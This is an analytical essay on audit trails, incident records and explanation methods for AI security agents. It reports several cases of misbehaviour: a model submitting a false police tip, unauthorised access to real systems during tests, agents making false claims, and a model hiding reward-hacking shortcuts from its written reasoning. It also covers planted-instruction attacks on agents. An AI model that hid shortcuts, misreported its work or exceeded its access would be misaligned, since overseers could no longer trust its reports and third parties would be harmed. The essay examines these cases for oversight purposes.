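Hashes reveal a change but can't restore the original record. Write-once storage prevents records from being overwritten or deleted until a set date. Cloud providers offer this as a setting, sometimes with a weaker mode in which certain administrators can still delete records. In the strict mode, nobody can delete records, including the owner, so a password logged by accident also stays until that date.

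The route to that storage needs protection as well. An intruder who takes over the agent's server will probably look for the logs there. A one-way log channel lets the server send records but not read, change or delete them afterwards. The strictest kind is a data diode, hardware with a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other. A cheaper version gives the server permission only to add records.

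A data diode carries data only one way, so the sender gets no confirmation that a record arrived. The orchestration layer can number its records so that the receiver can detect gaps. It can also send a short signal every minute, even when nothing has happened, and the SOC should investigate if the signals stop. An intruder on the sending side can't erase earlier records through the diode, but could still send false new ones.

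### A sealed record can still be false

All of these methods protect a record once the layer seals it. They do not show that the record was true when it was sealed, or that the layer logged everything that mattered.

If the agent writes that it checked the accountant's mailbox and found a new forwarding rule when its search had actually failed, the chain will preserve that false statement. This could realistically happen. The abstract of *The Agent Has Root*, a talk by someone who has run a seven-node fleet of agents, lists agents that failed silently, made false claims and acted on false facts.

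The layer can reduce the problem by taking each record from the component closest to the event. The mail server can supply the record of the search, and the account system can supply the record of the suspension. A SOC can then compare the agent's own report with these records. It could also reconcile the audit trail with the systems' records every day. If the account system shows twelve suspensions by agents and the audit trail contains eleven, the trail is missing an action, even if the other eleven are well sealed.

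### The Cyber Agent Coordination Protocol

*From Playbooks to Decisions* (Addington, 2026) proposes a protocol that builds the audit trail from the handovers between agents. A Hunter searches telemetry and proposes an action but can't carry it out. A Policy agent authorises or rejects the proposal, and a Responder carries out approved actions. Within the Policy agent, a language model may suggest how to interpret a rule, but only a deterministic rule engine can grant permission.

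The agents communicate in messages with fixed fields, which leaves less room for hidden instructions than free conversation does:

| Message | From and to | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Hunter to Policy agent | Location and hash of the evidence, proposed command, estimated risk |
| Evaluate | Policy agent to Responder | Risk score, the rule that applies, accept or reject, signature |
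| Commit | Responder to ledger | What changed, a signature over the two earlier messages, hash of the previous entry |
| Rollback | Responder to ledger and Hunter | Error code, signature, hash of the previous entry |

Every message also includes the task's number. The ledger consists of fast local logs, each a hash chain, and the system periodically copies their Merkle roots to a shared append-only log.

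A completed cycle produces a Decision Card. In Addington's example, the Hunter reports that an intruder may be moving between machines, the Policy agent cites rule ROE-SEC-04 and a risk score of 0.87, and the Responder isolates a machine and restricts its outgoing traffic. A reviewer can trace the evidence, rule and result on one card instead of searching three agents' logs.

The sample card lacks fields for several things the accountant's reviewer would need: the versions of the model and its instructions, the rejected options, the time of each step and any human approver. Addington plans to add policy versions. The rollback message has an error code, which suits failed commands better than commands that worked but should never have run. The message also bypasses the Policy agent, which may need information about reversals when it authorises the next action.

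It's also unclear whether the Hunter has to sign its proposal. Addington first says both the Hunter and the Policy agent must sign before execution, but later calls the Hunter's signature optional. Without it, a reviewer would have weaker evidence of where a proposal came from.

The sample card also shows the limits of sealing, apparently by accident. Its evidence hash begins with e3b0c442, like the SHA-256 hash of an empty file. The value is almost certainly a placeholder, but in a working system, a card like this could have valid signatures and an unbroken chain even if its hash covered no evidence. The Policy agent could reject empty evidence, but it would still need a way to tell whether evidence was relevant.

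Addington tested the protocol on 50 simulated attacks. Two analysts had to find the evidence and the rule that justified each action. They averaged 8.6 seconds with chat-style logs and 4.9 seconds with Decision Cards, a drop of 43%. The cards also did better than structured logs that had the same fields but no signatures or chains, but Addington doesn't report by how much. Signatures don't make a page easier to read, so I expect most of the gain came from the layout. A real audit involves much harder questions than the ones in this test.

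In a second test, Addington tried 100 times to mislead the Hunter with planted instructions, and none of the attempts led to an action outside the policy. The attacks targeted only the Hunter, the agent with no power to act, and the test didn't count harmful actions that the policy allowed. Coordination added 22 milliseconds per decision, compared with 1.2 seconds for the language model, so speed is a weak reason to leave out such records.

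### Three failures of record-keeping

In August 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio reported a defect in the audit log of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's files. The log normally lists the files Copilot opened to answer a request, but in some cases it recorded the request and left out the file. Microsoft fixed the defect that month.

An administrator searching the log for everyone who had seen a confidential contract could therefore have missed an employee who read it through Copilot. Write-once storage would have preserved the incomplete entry. The fix couldn't add the missing files to old entries, so a search that finds no readers before August 2025 is weak evidence that nobody read the contract before then.

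In the second failure, a record existed but nobody noticed it. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to 102.5 The Bone's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

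Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found it in their own records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. They had held it since July without knowing what it was. The tip was written as if by a person who had seen someone near the scene, and nothing in the quoted text identified the sender as software.

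Anthropic judged in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact. The police called the delay unacceptable. A delay of 72 days could be much more serious in a SOC, because an agent that wrongly closes alerts may repeat the mistake every night until someone reads the audit trail.

The third failure was an incomplete search. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The search missed a set of transcripts from other tests in which Claude also had internet access. In August, the company came across them while preparing material for an outside evaluator and found a fourth case, from January.

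Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. It found the same four cases and no others as severe. That is reassuring, although Claude may share some blind spots with the models under review, which come from the same company.

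In all four cases, the test's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test to the real internet. A perfect copy of what the model saw would therefore contain that false statement, so a reviewer also needs the network's record of which connections were open.

### What three US agencies advised in October 2026

A week after Anthropic's report on the false tip, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents of this kind in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is their term for advanced AI. The advice is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but the agencies say it may also apply to those that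 deploy them, which could include a SOC.

The practices cover incident preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Response includes collecting, retaining and analysing evidence. An organisation should verify and strengthen an agent's containment before restarting it. The organisation should also coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

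The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. If an attacker's planted text directed the agent, they count the action as instructed, so it isn't the primary cause of a control incident. Suppose an agent tries to get around its limits and suspend fifty accounts. To classify this, the SOC has to know whether the agent was following instructions planted in a log entry or email. The commands would be identical either way, so the SOC can only find out from a copy of the text the model received.

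They also define near-misses, which create a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. The rule engine's refusal of a sixth suspension might qualify, but an audit trail that records only completed actions would omit it.

Some of the preparations would directly improve the records. The agencies advise organisations to send an agent's network traffic through a monitored gateway, which creates a record that doesn't depend on the agent's own account. They recommend a channel for outsiders to report problems, since someone like the accountant may well be the first to know that the suspension was a mistake. They also recommend drills, and a SOC could run one by picking an old action at random and asking someone who wasn't on shift to reconstruct it from the trail.

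Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the advice leaves victims dangerously exposed. It is at least true that voluntary practices can't compel a company to tell a victim anything, and the Philadelphia police depended on Anthropic to learn what had happened.

### Why a replay may give a different answer

The accountant's reviewer might want to rerun the agent on the same case to see what it does, but NIST, NSA and CISA describe such agents as nondeterministic, meaning the same input can lead to different actions.

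One cause is deliberate randomness. A language model calculates probabilities for the next piece of text, and the software usually picks at random among the likely ones. Engineers can switch this off, but small differences may remain because computers round numbers. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A busy server may add numbers in a different order between runs, and when two words are almost equally likely, the difference in rounding can change which one is chosen.

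Small differences accumulate over a long investigation. If an agent had a 98% chance of repeating each of 20 steps, and the steps were independent, it would repeat all 20 about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). The data and tools available to the agent also change. By March, the forwarding rule has gone, the threat feed may no longer list the foreign address, and the supplier may have withdrawn the model.

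The layer can remove some of this variation by saving every tool's reply and returning it during the replay. It must also block real commands, or the test might suspend the accountant again. The rule engine's part is easier to replay if the layer saved the rules and facts from that night.

Repeated replays can still be informative. If the agent suspends the account in 97 of 100 runs, the evidence consistently leads this model to suspension. If it does so in 55, the outcome was close to chance, and the company may want to require a person's approval for similar cases. Neither result establishes why the agent chose suspension that night, and even a consistent decision can be wrong.

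### What the records cost

Storage is probably the smaller cost. Suppose an investigation makes 20 calls to the model with 200 kilobytes of text each. That is 4 megabytes per case. A SOC with 500 alerts a day would store 2 gigabytes a day, or 730 gigabytes a year, which would fit on a laptop. Much of the text repeats between calls, so the layer can save each piece once and refer to it by its hash.

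The underlying telemetry may be far larger, and keeping it ready to search costs more than archiving it. Zorz (2026), in *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, reports that CISA wants federal agencies to plan their logging so that they can use the logs during an attack. A cheap archive that takes three days to search may be good enough for investigating the accountant's complaint but useless during an intrusion.

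Keeping too few records can also cause unnecessary disruption. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that organisations may fail to grasp the scope of an AI incident and shut down more than they need to. If a SOC can't find out which cases a faulty agent handled, it may have to switch off every agent and recheck every case.

Privacy is harder to manage. The accountant's case may contain her private emails, location and holiday plans, along with messages from clients who don't know that an agent read them. A complete audit trail collects this material from many investigations in one place, where an intruder or a curious colleague could find it. Write-once storage also prevents the company from deleting it early.

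A company can encrypt personal material, such as emails, store it separately, and put only its hash in the permanent chain. When the company no longer needs the material, it destroys the key, which makes the emails unreadable but leaves the chain valid. If the hashed value is short, anyone with the hash can find the value by hashing guesses until one matches. A six-digit employee number has only a million possibilities, which a computer can try in about a second. Adding a long random number to the value before hashing prevents this, provided the company keeps that number secret and destroys it with the key.

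Once the key is gone, a later reviewer can verify that the agent received some evidence at 03:14, but not what it was. The company therefore has to keep the key for at least as long as people may reasonably dispute a suspension. It might keep keys for ordinary closed alerts for a few months and keys for containment actions for several years, because someone the agent locked out has more reason to ask for the evidence than someone whose alert it closed.

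## How far can a learned model's decision be explained?

Suppose the company has kept every record of the accountant's suspension, and she asks why a program locked her out. She is asking both why the orchestration layer allowed the suspension and why the model classified her sign-in as hostile. The company can answer the first question completely from its records. Any answer to the second will be partial, and some of the usual answers are misleading.

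### What a rule trace explains

The sample rule for suspending an account had four conditions. A rule trace lists the fact the engine used for each of them:

| Condition | Fact used that night | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The account belongs to ordinary staff | The staff directory lists her in the finance team | True |
| The mail log shows a new forwarding rule | Someone created one at 03:12 | True |
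| An analyst approved in the last 10 minutes | Approval at 03:16, request at 03:17 | True |
| The agent has suspended fewer than 5 accounts this hour | No earlier suspensions | True |

This explains the engine's decision completely, because nothing else could have influenced it. The reviewer can also change a fact and work out what would have happened. If the analyst had approved at 03:06, for example, the approval would have lapsed and the engine would have refused.

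The trace doesn't explain why the agent proposed the suspension. It would look the same if the agent had done so for a bad reason or almost at random. Similarly, if a rule requires a model's risk score to be above 0.8, the trace can show that the score was 0.9 but not why the model gave that score.

### Dividing a risk score among the evidence

Many detection tools score sign-ins with a learned model that is too complicated for a person to read. Feature attribution methods are meant to explain such a score by giving each input, or "feature", a share of it. One of the most common, SHAP, uses Shapley values, originally a game theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

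Take a model with only two features, and suppose it gives these risk scores:

| What the model knows about the sign-in | Risk score |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.1 |
| Several failed logins only | 0.4 |
| A new country only | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 |

The Shapley value of feature *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of features, S is a set of features that doesn't include *i*, and v(S) is the score when the model knows only the features in S. The sum covers every possible S. In practice, this means adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much the score rises when feature *i* joins. Two features have two possible orders:

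| Order | Failed logins add | New country adds |
|---|---|---|
| Failed logins first | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 |
| New country first | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average | **0.45** | **0.35** |

The two contributions add up to 0.80, which is the difference between the full score of 0.9 and the starting score of 0.1.

The calculation grows quickly because each extra feature doubles the number of combinations. For the 5G system's anomaly detector, which has 17 features, it would require 2¹⁷ = 131,072 scores for a single case. SHAP software therefore takes shortcuts. According to *XALIGN* (2026), a study of explanation methods, TreeSHAP uses the structure of models built from decision trees, while KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of combinations.

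### What the contributions leave out

A contribution of 0.45 from failed logins describes how the model's score behaves, but it doesn't establish that those logins had anything to do with an attack. The accountant may have changed her password before her holiday and forgotten the new one. The model may also have learned to treat a new country as suspicious because most foreign sign-ins in its training data happened to come from attackers.

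The contributions also don't show that the score is right, since an explanation can accurately describe how a model reached a wrong verdict. If the accountant had signed in from her hotel, the verdict would be wrong, but the contributions would still add up to the score.

They also depend on the baseline, which is whatever the software uses in place of a missing feature. The example above compares the accountant with someone who signs in from her usual country with no failed logins. If the baseline were instead a sales representative who is always in a new country, the starting score would be 0.3. The accountant's new country would then contribute nothing, since the baseline has one too, and her failed logins would contribute 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The model, the sign-in and the score of 0.9 are the same in both calculations, but only the first attributes part of the score to the new country.

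Finally, the contributions do not show how features combine. In the example, the two features together raise the score by 0.3 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley formula gives half of this extra to each. Suppose a second model scores 0.55 for failed logins alone and 0.45 for a new country alone, with the other two scores unchanged. Its contributions are also exactly 0.45 and 0.35, so both models would give the same explanation of the accountant's score. But if the SOC raises an alert at 0.5, the second model, unlike the first, would flag every employee who mistypes a password several times.

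### When two methods explain the same decision

LIME, another common method, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records the model's score for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to those scores. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT use the internal workings of a neural network to compare the case with a reference case, such as an input of all zeros. If all four methods revealed what a model relied on, they should rank the features in roughly the same order.

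Methods for explaining a model's decisions often disagree about which features mattered most. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, compared the feature rankings that different methods produced on four public collections of network traffic. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. For one neural network on one dataset, the correlation between two of the methods, LIME and SHAP, was −0.137. An analyst who switched from one to the other would have got an almost unrelated list of reasons for the same model's decisions.

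The average correlation over all pairs was between 0.256 and 0.309 on each dataset. These averages are harder to interpret because many pairs differ in the model as well as the method, and the explanations for two different models may differ for good reason.

Other tests have found more agreement. In *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026), SHAP and LIME ranked the same three features as most important for two models that look for malicious circuits hidden in computer chips. So how much the methods disagree depends on the task, and a SOC would have to measure this on its own detector.

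That measurement is easy to get wrong. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that can automatically restrict a risky session and keeps the SHAP breakdown in its audit record. The paper reports that LIME and SHAP agreed on the top three features in 91.4% of 500 high-risk cases. But it applied LIME to a model that its version of SHAP couldn't handle, so the SHAP results apparently came from a different model. In that case, the 91.4% agreement suggests that the two models relied on similar features, but is very little evidence of whether either method explained its model correctly.

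Two methods can also agree because they share an assumption. El-Mahmoud and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.971 between versions of DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients that explained the same network and chose their reference cases by the same rule. As the baseline example shows, that choice alone can change the explanation. *XALIGN*, which used weather and credit data, concludes that agreement makes an explanation less likely to be an artefact of one method but doesn't prove that the relationship the model learned is correct or causal.

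### Questions about impossible traffic

These methods run the model on invented cases, some of which are impossible. LIME might create a copy of the accountant's sign-in that comes from both a new country and an address in her own office. In network traffic, it might create a connection whose largest packet is smaller than its average packet. The model still scores these impossible cases, and the scores affect the explanation even though they have no practical meaning.

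El-Mahmoud and colleagues call this "domain blindness". They prove that if a method tests models only on valid cases, any two models that respond identically to those cases get identical explanations. Without that restriction, two models that behave identically on all real traffic can get different explanations. A dishonest supplier could exploit this by building a detector that relies on one feature for real sign-ins and a more acceptable one for impossible cases. Earlier research found that models can detect the altered cases that LIME and SHAP use and cause both methods to give misleading explanations.

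El-Mahmoud and colleagues also built versions of the methods that repair impossible cases or choose more realistic reference cases. In six of twelve tests, ordinary LIME had picked the same top features every time it ran, which looks reliable. With the modified version, the average overlap between runs in those six tests fell to 0.575, where 1 means identical lists. Two lists of five features that share four have an overlap of 4/6, or 0.67. The modified version also samples cases differently, so the test can't isolate the effect of removing impossible ones. It does show that a method can give the same answer every time because of how it generates its cases.

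### Testing whether an attribution is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the decision. The usual test is to take a feature that the explanation ranks highly, replace its value with an average, and check whether the model's score changes as much as the explanation predicts.

On this test, El-Mahmoud and colleagues found average correlations for the neural networks of 0.63 with SHAP, 0.57 with Integrated Gradients, 0.51 with DeepLIFT and 0.28 with LIME. With the modified versions, LIME fell to −0.07 and DeepLIFT moved ahead of Integrated Gradients. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) tested the same four methods on 2,000 alerts with a different kind of neural network, and DeepLIFT did better than SHAP. A SOC therefore can't choose the most faithful method from a published ranking.

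The test itself may have the same flaw as the explanations it evaluates, because replacing one feature with its average can also create an impossible case. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) warns that tests of this kind have severe limitations.

Formal explanations avoid some of these problems by using logic to find a minimal set of features that guarantees the model's output. For the two-feature model with an alert threshold of 0.5, that set would be both features, because neither is enough alone. *Extending XReason* (2025) compared such explanations with SHAP and LIME on intrusion detectors. The average correlation with the formal explanations was only 0.14 for SHAP and 0.18 for LIME, even though SHAP gave identical results when run twice. SHAP divides up a score, while a formal explanation finds what guarantees a verdict, so the low correlation doesn't necessarily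 mean that SHAP was wrong. But an analyst who reads the SHAP ranking as a list of what decided the case would usually be mistaken.

In *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025), a logic-based method called VoTE-XAI gave more consistent explanations than SHAP for attacks of the same type, and SHAP sometimes missed features that matter for security. Part of the study's test for correctness was whether an explanation matched how the attack is known to work. Such a match is useful for diagnosing an attack, but it is a risky test of whether the explanation is faithful to the model. If a detector has learned to rely on an irrelevant feature, a faithful explanation should include that feature, and an explanation that matched the known attack instead would hide the problem.

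Attributions can still help engineers find a detector's recurring errors, especially across thousands of cases. If "new country" ranks highest for most false positives, the engineers can investigate that feature first. An attribution is much weaker as an explanation of a single suspension. A SOC that includes an attribution in the audit trail should at least record the method, its settings and the baseline, so that a reviewer can repeat the calculation and try another baseline.

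### Reasons that a language model writes

A ranking of features isn't easy to read, and *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) suggests that language models could translate it into terms analysts use. That may well make it more usable. However, a language model would turn each of the two nearly unrelated rankings from LIME and SHAP into a convincing paragraph, and the analyst would normally read only one of them.

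Agents built on language models pose a further problem because their input may be hundreds of pages of logs and emails, which don't divide neatly into 17 features. The explanation is usually text the model writes itself, either as reasoning before it decides or as a summary afterwards.

A summary written after a decision may only be a plausible reason for it. Reasoning written before the decision is better evidence, because the model takes its earlier text as input as it continues, so that text can influence the decision. But the text may leave out other influences. The agent might give the forwarding rule as its reason for suspending the accountant, when it would have suspended anyone who signed in from that country at night.

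Training can make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut means getting a good grade without properly doing the task, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. By the end, the model's reasoning mentioned shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them had risen from 11.2% to 36.4%.

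*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more details from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26% during training, so a drop in shortcuts doesn't explain why the model mentioned them less. If it took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the grading no longer covered the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

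A SOC could create similar pressure by accident. If analysts give low ratings to reports that admit to guessing, and the supplier trains the agent on those ratings, the agent may learn to stop mentioning guesses, whether or not it stops guessing. It would be safer to rate the verdict and the cited evidence, and leave the reasoning out of the training.

More generally, researchers have found that capable models can do a growing amount of reasoning without writing it down.

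### Checking a written reason by replay

A reviewer can test a written reason by changing the evidence. The layer saved every tool's reply from that night, so an engineer can replay the case many times, remove one item, and count how often the agent still proposes suspension. The results might look like this:

| Evidence given to the agent | Suspensions in 100 replays |
|---|---|
| Everything | 97 |
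| Without the forwarding rule | 94 |
| Without the foreign address | 22 |
| Without both | 3 |

If the agent wrote that the forwarding rule was decisive, these results would contradict that explanation, because the foreign address mattered far more. The company might then want to check how the agent treats other employees who travel.

The replay has limits too. If the forwarding rule and the foreign address were each enough to produce the agent's decision, removing either one would leave the decision unchanged, and both would wrongly appear irrelevant. Removing evidence can also create an impossible case, such as an alert about a forwarding rule with no forwarding rule in the mailbox. Since the supplier may withdraw the model, the company should run the replay soon after each serious containment action instead of waiting for a complaint.

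### C-MADF: building explanation into the decision

Most of these methods explain a decision after a model has made it. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) proposes the Causal Multi-Agent Decision Framework (C-MADF), which builds part of the explanation into the decision process.

The system first uses old telemetry to learn a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. It starts by linking every pair of variables and then removes links that other variables can explain. For example, remote connections and failed logins may both rise on days when many people work from home. If the two are unrelated on days with equal numbers of home workers, the system removes the link between them.

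C-MADF then turns the graph into a roadmap of investigation stages, such as alert, evidence gathering, containment and resolution. It can move to a stage only if it has the evidence the roadmap requires. In the accountant's case, it couldn't go straight from the alert to suspending her account. It gives a probability of zero to any of its 18 possible actions that the roadmap forbids at the current stage. If the graph gives only weak support for a step, C-MADF may still take it but monitors it more closely and may pass the case to a person.

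People define the roadmap's stages in advance and decide which sequences make sense, so the roadmap doesn't come from the causal graph alone. The algorithm can also get the graph wrong, particularly if an attacker has altered the old telemetry. Zhang and colleagues prove that if at most a fraction ρ of steps at each point are invalid, an investigation of T steps will contain at most ρT invalid steps on average. For ρ = 0.02 and T = 10, that is 0.2 invalid steps. But nobody knows the true causal graph, so a SOC couldn't easily determine ρ.

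Two policies (learned rules for choosing actions) then select from the permitted steps. The "Blue" policy is rewarded mainly for stopping threats, and the "Red" policy mainly for preventing unjustified disruption. Red is the cautious side here, although a red team in security usually plays the attacker.

C-MADF measures how much the two policies disagree. Suppose they give these probabilities in the accountant's case:

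| Action | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the account | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Gather more evidence | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Close the case | 0.05 | 0.10 |

One of the measures Zhang and colleagues suggest is half the sum of the differences, which here is (0.60 + 0.55 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.60. If the SOC's limit were 0.5, the case would go to an analyst.

### What the transparency score measures

C-MADF also calculates an Explainability-Transparency Score (ETS) between 0 and 1, and escalates the case if it is too low:

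ETS = w₁ × clarity + w₂ × completeness + w₃ × confidence

The weights add up to 1, and each part combines three measurements:

| Part | It rises when... |
|---|---|
| Clarity | a few features dominate the attribution; a straight-line formula closely fits Blue's estimates of how good each action is; small changes to the input don't change the ranking of actions |
| Completeness | the system has seen many similar situations; Blue chooses a variety of actions in similar situations; the attribution covers a variety of features |
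| Confidence | Blue clearly prefers one action; its estimate of that action's value is stable; Blue and Red agree |

Only the straight-line fit comes close to measuring faithfulness, and with equal weights it would contribute at most one ninth of the score. A good fit shows only that a simple explanation of Blue's estimates *could* be accurate for this case. It doesn't test the explanation the analyst receives or account for Red's influence on the final action.

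Some of the other measurements conflict. Clarity rises when a few features dominate the attribution and when the ranking of actions is stable. Completeness rises when the attribution is more varied and when Blue acts differently in similar situations. Two decisions could therefore get the same total score for opposite reasons, so a SOC should show analysts the separate measurements as well as the total.

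The name "completeness" also overstates what the score measures. The score depends partly on how many similar situations the system has encountered before, which is different from having enough evidence about this accountant. A routine case could score well even if nobody had checked the mailbox.

Zhang and colleagues set the weights by comparing the score with a target for each training scenario. The target reflects whether the recommended action was correct, whether the steps were consistent with the causal graph, and whether the output was stable. It doesn't measure whether the explanation named the features that drove the decision. They report that high scores coincided with strong evidence and agreement between the policies, but give no figures. Some of this correlation was guaranteed, because the score includes that agreement.

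ETS therefore mostly measures agreement, stability and familiarity. It could help decide when to involve a person, but a high score isn't evidence that an explanation is faithful. Blue and Red read the same material, as Agentra's Validators do, and they also share a network design. If a poisoned log led both to the same wrong decision, their agreement would raise the score.

The published procedure puts the "simulate or execute" step before the steps that calculate the score and decide whether to escalate. If a SOC followed that order with real actions, the analyst could receive the accountant's case after the suspension. The orchestration layer should calculate the score before it acts.

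### Fewer false positives on CICIoT2023

Zhang and colleagues tested C-MADF on CICIoT2023, a public dataset of normal traffic and attacks involving internet-connected devices. They compared it with three recent detectors and with versions of C-MADF that lacked one part:

| System | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUGAT-LSTM | 0.979 | 0.905 | 11.2% |
| BiLSTM IDS | 0.982 | 0.915 | 9.7% |
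| Hybrid Weighted-XGBoost | 0.985 | 0.941 | 8.4% |
| **C-MADF** | 0.997 | 0.961 | 1.8% |
| C-MADF without the causal model | 0.903 | 0.959 | 59.4% |
| C-MADF without Red | 0.963 | 0.963 | 21.2% |
| C-MADF without Blue | 0.957 | 0.972 | 25.1% |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a system treats as attacks. C-MADF cut it to 1.8% and caught more attacks than the three ordinary detectors, so the improvement didn't come simply from a higher threshold for raising alarms. The combination of parts seems to matter a great deal, because every reduced version had more false positives than any of the three detectors.

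C-MADF's precision of 0.997 partly reflects its test set, in which roughly 85% of cases were attacks, judging by the published figures. In most SOCs, nearly all activity is harmless. If only 10 of 1,000 cases were attacks, the same detection rates would give about 9.6 correct alarms and 17.8 false ones, for a precision of 0.35. C-MADF would still do better than the XGBoost detector, whose precision would be about 0.10, but an agent that contained every case C-MADF flagged would be wrong about two times in three.

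Zhang and colleagues also don't report how many cases C-MADF escalated. A system can reduce its mistakes by passing difficult cases to people, so a SOC would need that number to judge how much work C-MADF saves. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the data comes from a laboratory and that the system still needs tests with production logs and human operators.

More importantly, the test measured detection, and better detection doesn't make an explanation more faithful. C-MADF can give the accountant's reviewer a record of which stages the investigation went through and where the two policies disagreed. The record of stages is as exact as a rule trace, but a learned model still decides whether the evidence at each stage should have convinced Blue.

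### The case for a model that people can read

If it is so hard to explain a complicated model, an organisation could use a simple one. An interpretable model is one whose own workings a person can follow, such as a short decision tree or a scorecard. For suspicious sign-ins, a scorecard might look like this:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| New country | +2 |
| Several failed logins | +1 |
| New rule that forwards mail outside the company | +3 |
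| Approved travel in the calendar | −3 |

Suppose the agent may propose suspension only if a sign-in scores 4 points or more. With the first three findings, the accountant's sign-in would score 6 if the layer didn't have her holiday request. With the request, it would score 3, and anyone could check from the arithmetic that the agent couldn't propose suspending her.

The scorecard's explanation is faithful because it is the same calculation that produced the decision. LIME explains a simpler substitute for the original model, and the *XAI* survey notes that the explanation may not be true of the original. The accountant can also dispute specific parts of the scorecard, by showing that her travel was approved or arguing that a new country shouldn't count for 2 points. The company can correct a bad weight and calculate which past cases the correction would have changed.

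A scorecard can be clear and still be wrong. It can also become unreadable if engineers keep adding to it, and an attacker who obtains a copy can try to stay below the threshold. But a complicated model can also be wrong, and its mistakes are harder to find.

The main objection to simple models is that they may perform much worse on complex evidence. A scorecard can count failed logins, but it can't recognize that a supplier's emailed request to change bank details sounds odd, or decide what to search for next. The best language model that Wang and colleagues tested found far more of the evidence than a fixed set of searches did. A SOC that gave up that ability for a clearer explanation might leave many more attackers in its network.

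That evidence is strong for investigation, where the agent has to search through millions of varied records, but weaker for the final verdict. Once an agent has found the forwarding rule and the holiday request, a simple model may be able to weigh them nearly as well as a complex one. More complex models aren't always better on tidy data. On CICIoT2023, the XGBoost detector, which combines many decision trees, did better than both neural networks. But XGBoost isn't readable itself, because it may use hundreds of trees, so the result doesn't show that a short scorecard would do as well. A SOC could find out by testing a scorecard on its own closed cases.

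The two approaches can also work together. A language model could search the logs and answer narrow questions, such as "Does this email ask for a change of bank details?", and link to the email. A scorecard would then combine the answers, and the rule engine would check whether the action is allowed. An analyst can verify each answer by reading the linked email, which is much easier than working out why a model weighed hundreds of pages as it did.

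The agent's choice of searches remains unexplained because it still comes from the language model. The scorecard can't subtract points for a holiday request that the agent never looked for. For common kinds of case, the layer can reduce this risk by requiring certain searches, such as a calendar check in the accountant's case, before it calculates a score.

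## Do explanations help people catch the agent's mistakes?

In the accountant's case, an analyst approved the suspension at 03:16 and the layer carried it out a minute later. If he only read the agent's summary, found it convincing and clicked "approve", his approval put a name on the record but gave very little protection against a mistake. An approval step is a safeguard only if the reviewer has time to object before the action runs and can judge it on something other than the agent's own account.

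### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), this bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice, for example by suspending the accountant's account because the agent misread a sign-in from her hotel. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem that the system didn't flag, such as a thief's forwarding rule in a case the agent called harmless. Errors of omission are harder to discover because there is no locked-out user to complain.

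The safety report cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra work. Participants with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. So requiring a written reason to reject a suspension, but only one click to approve it, pushes analysts towards approval.

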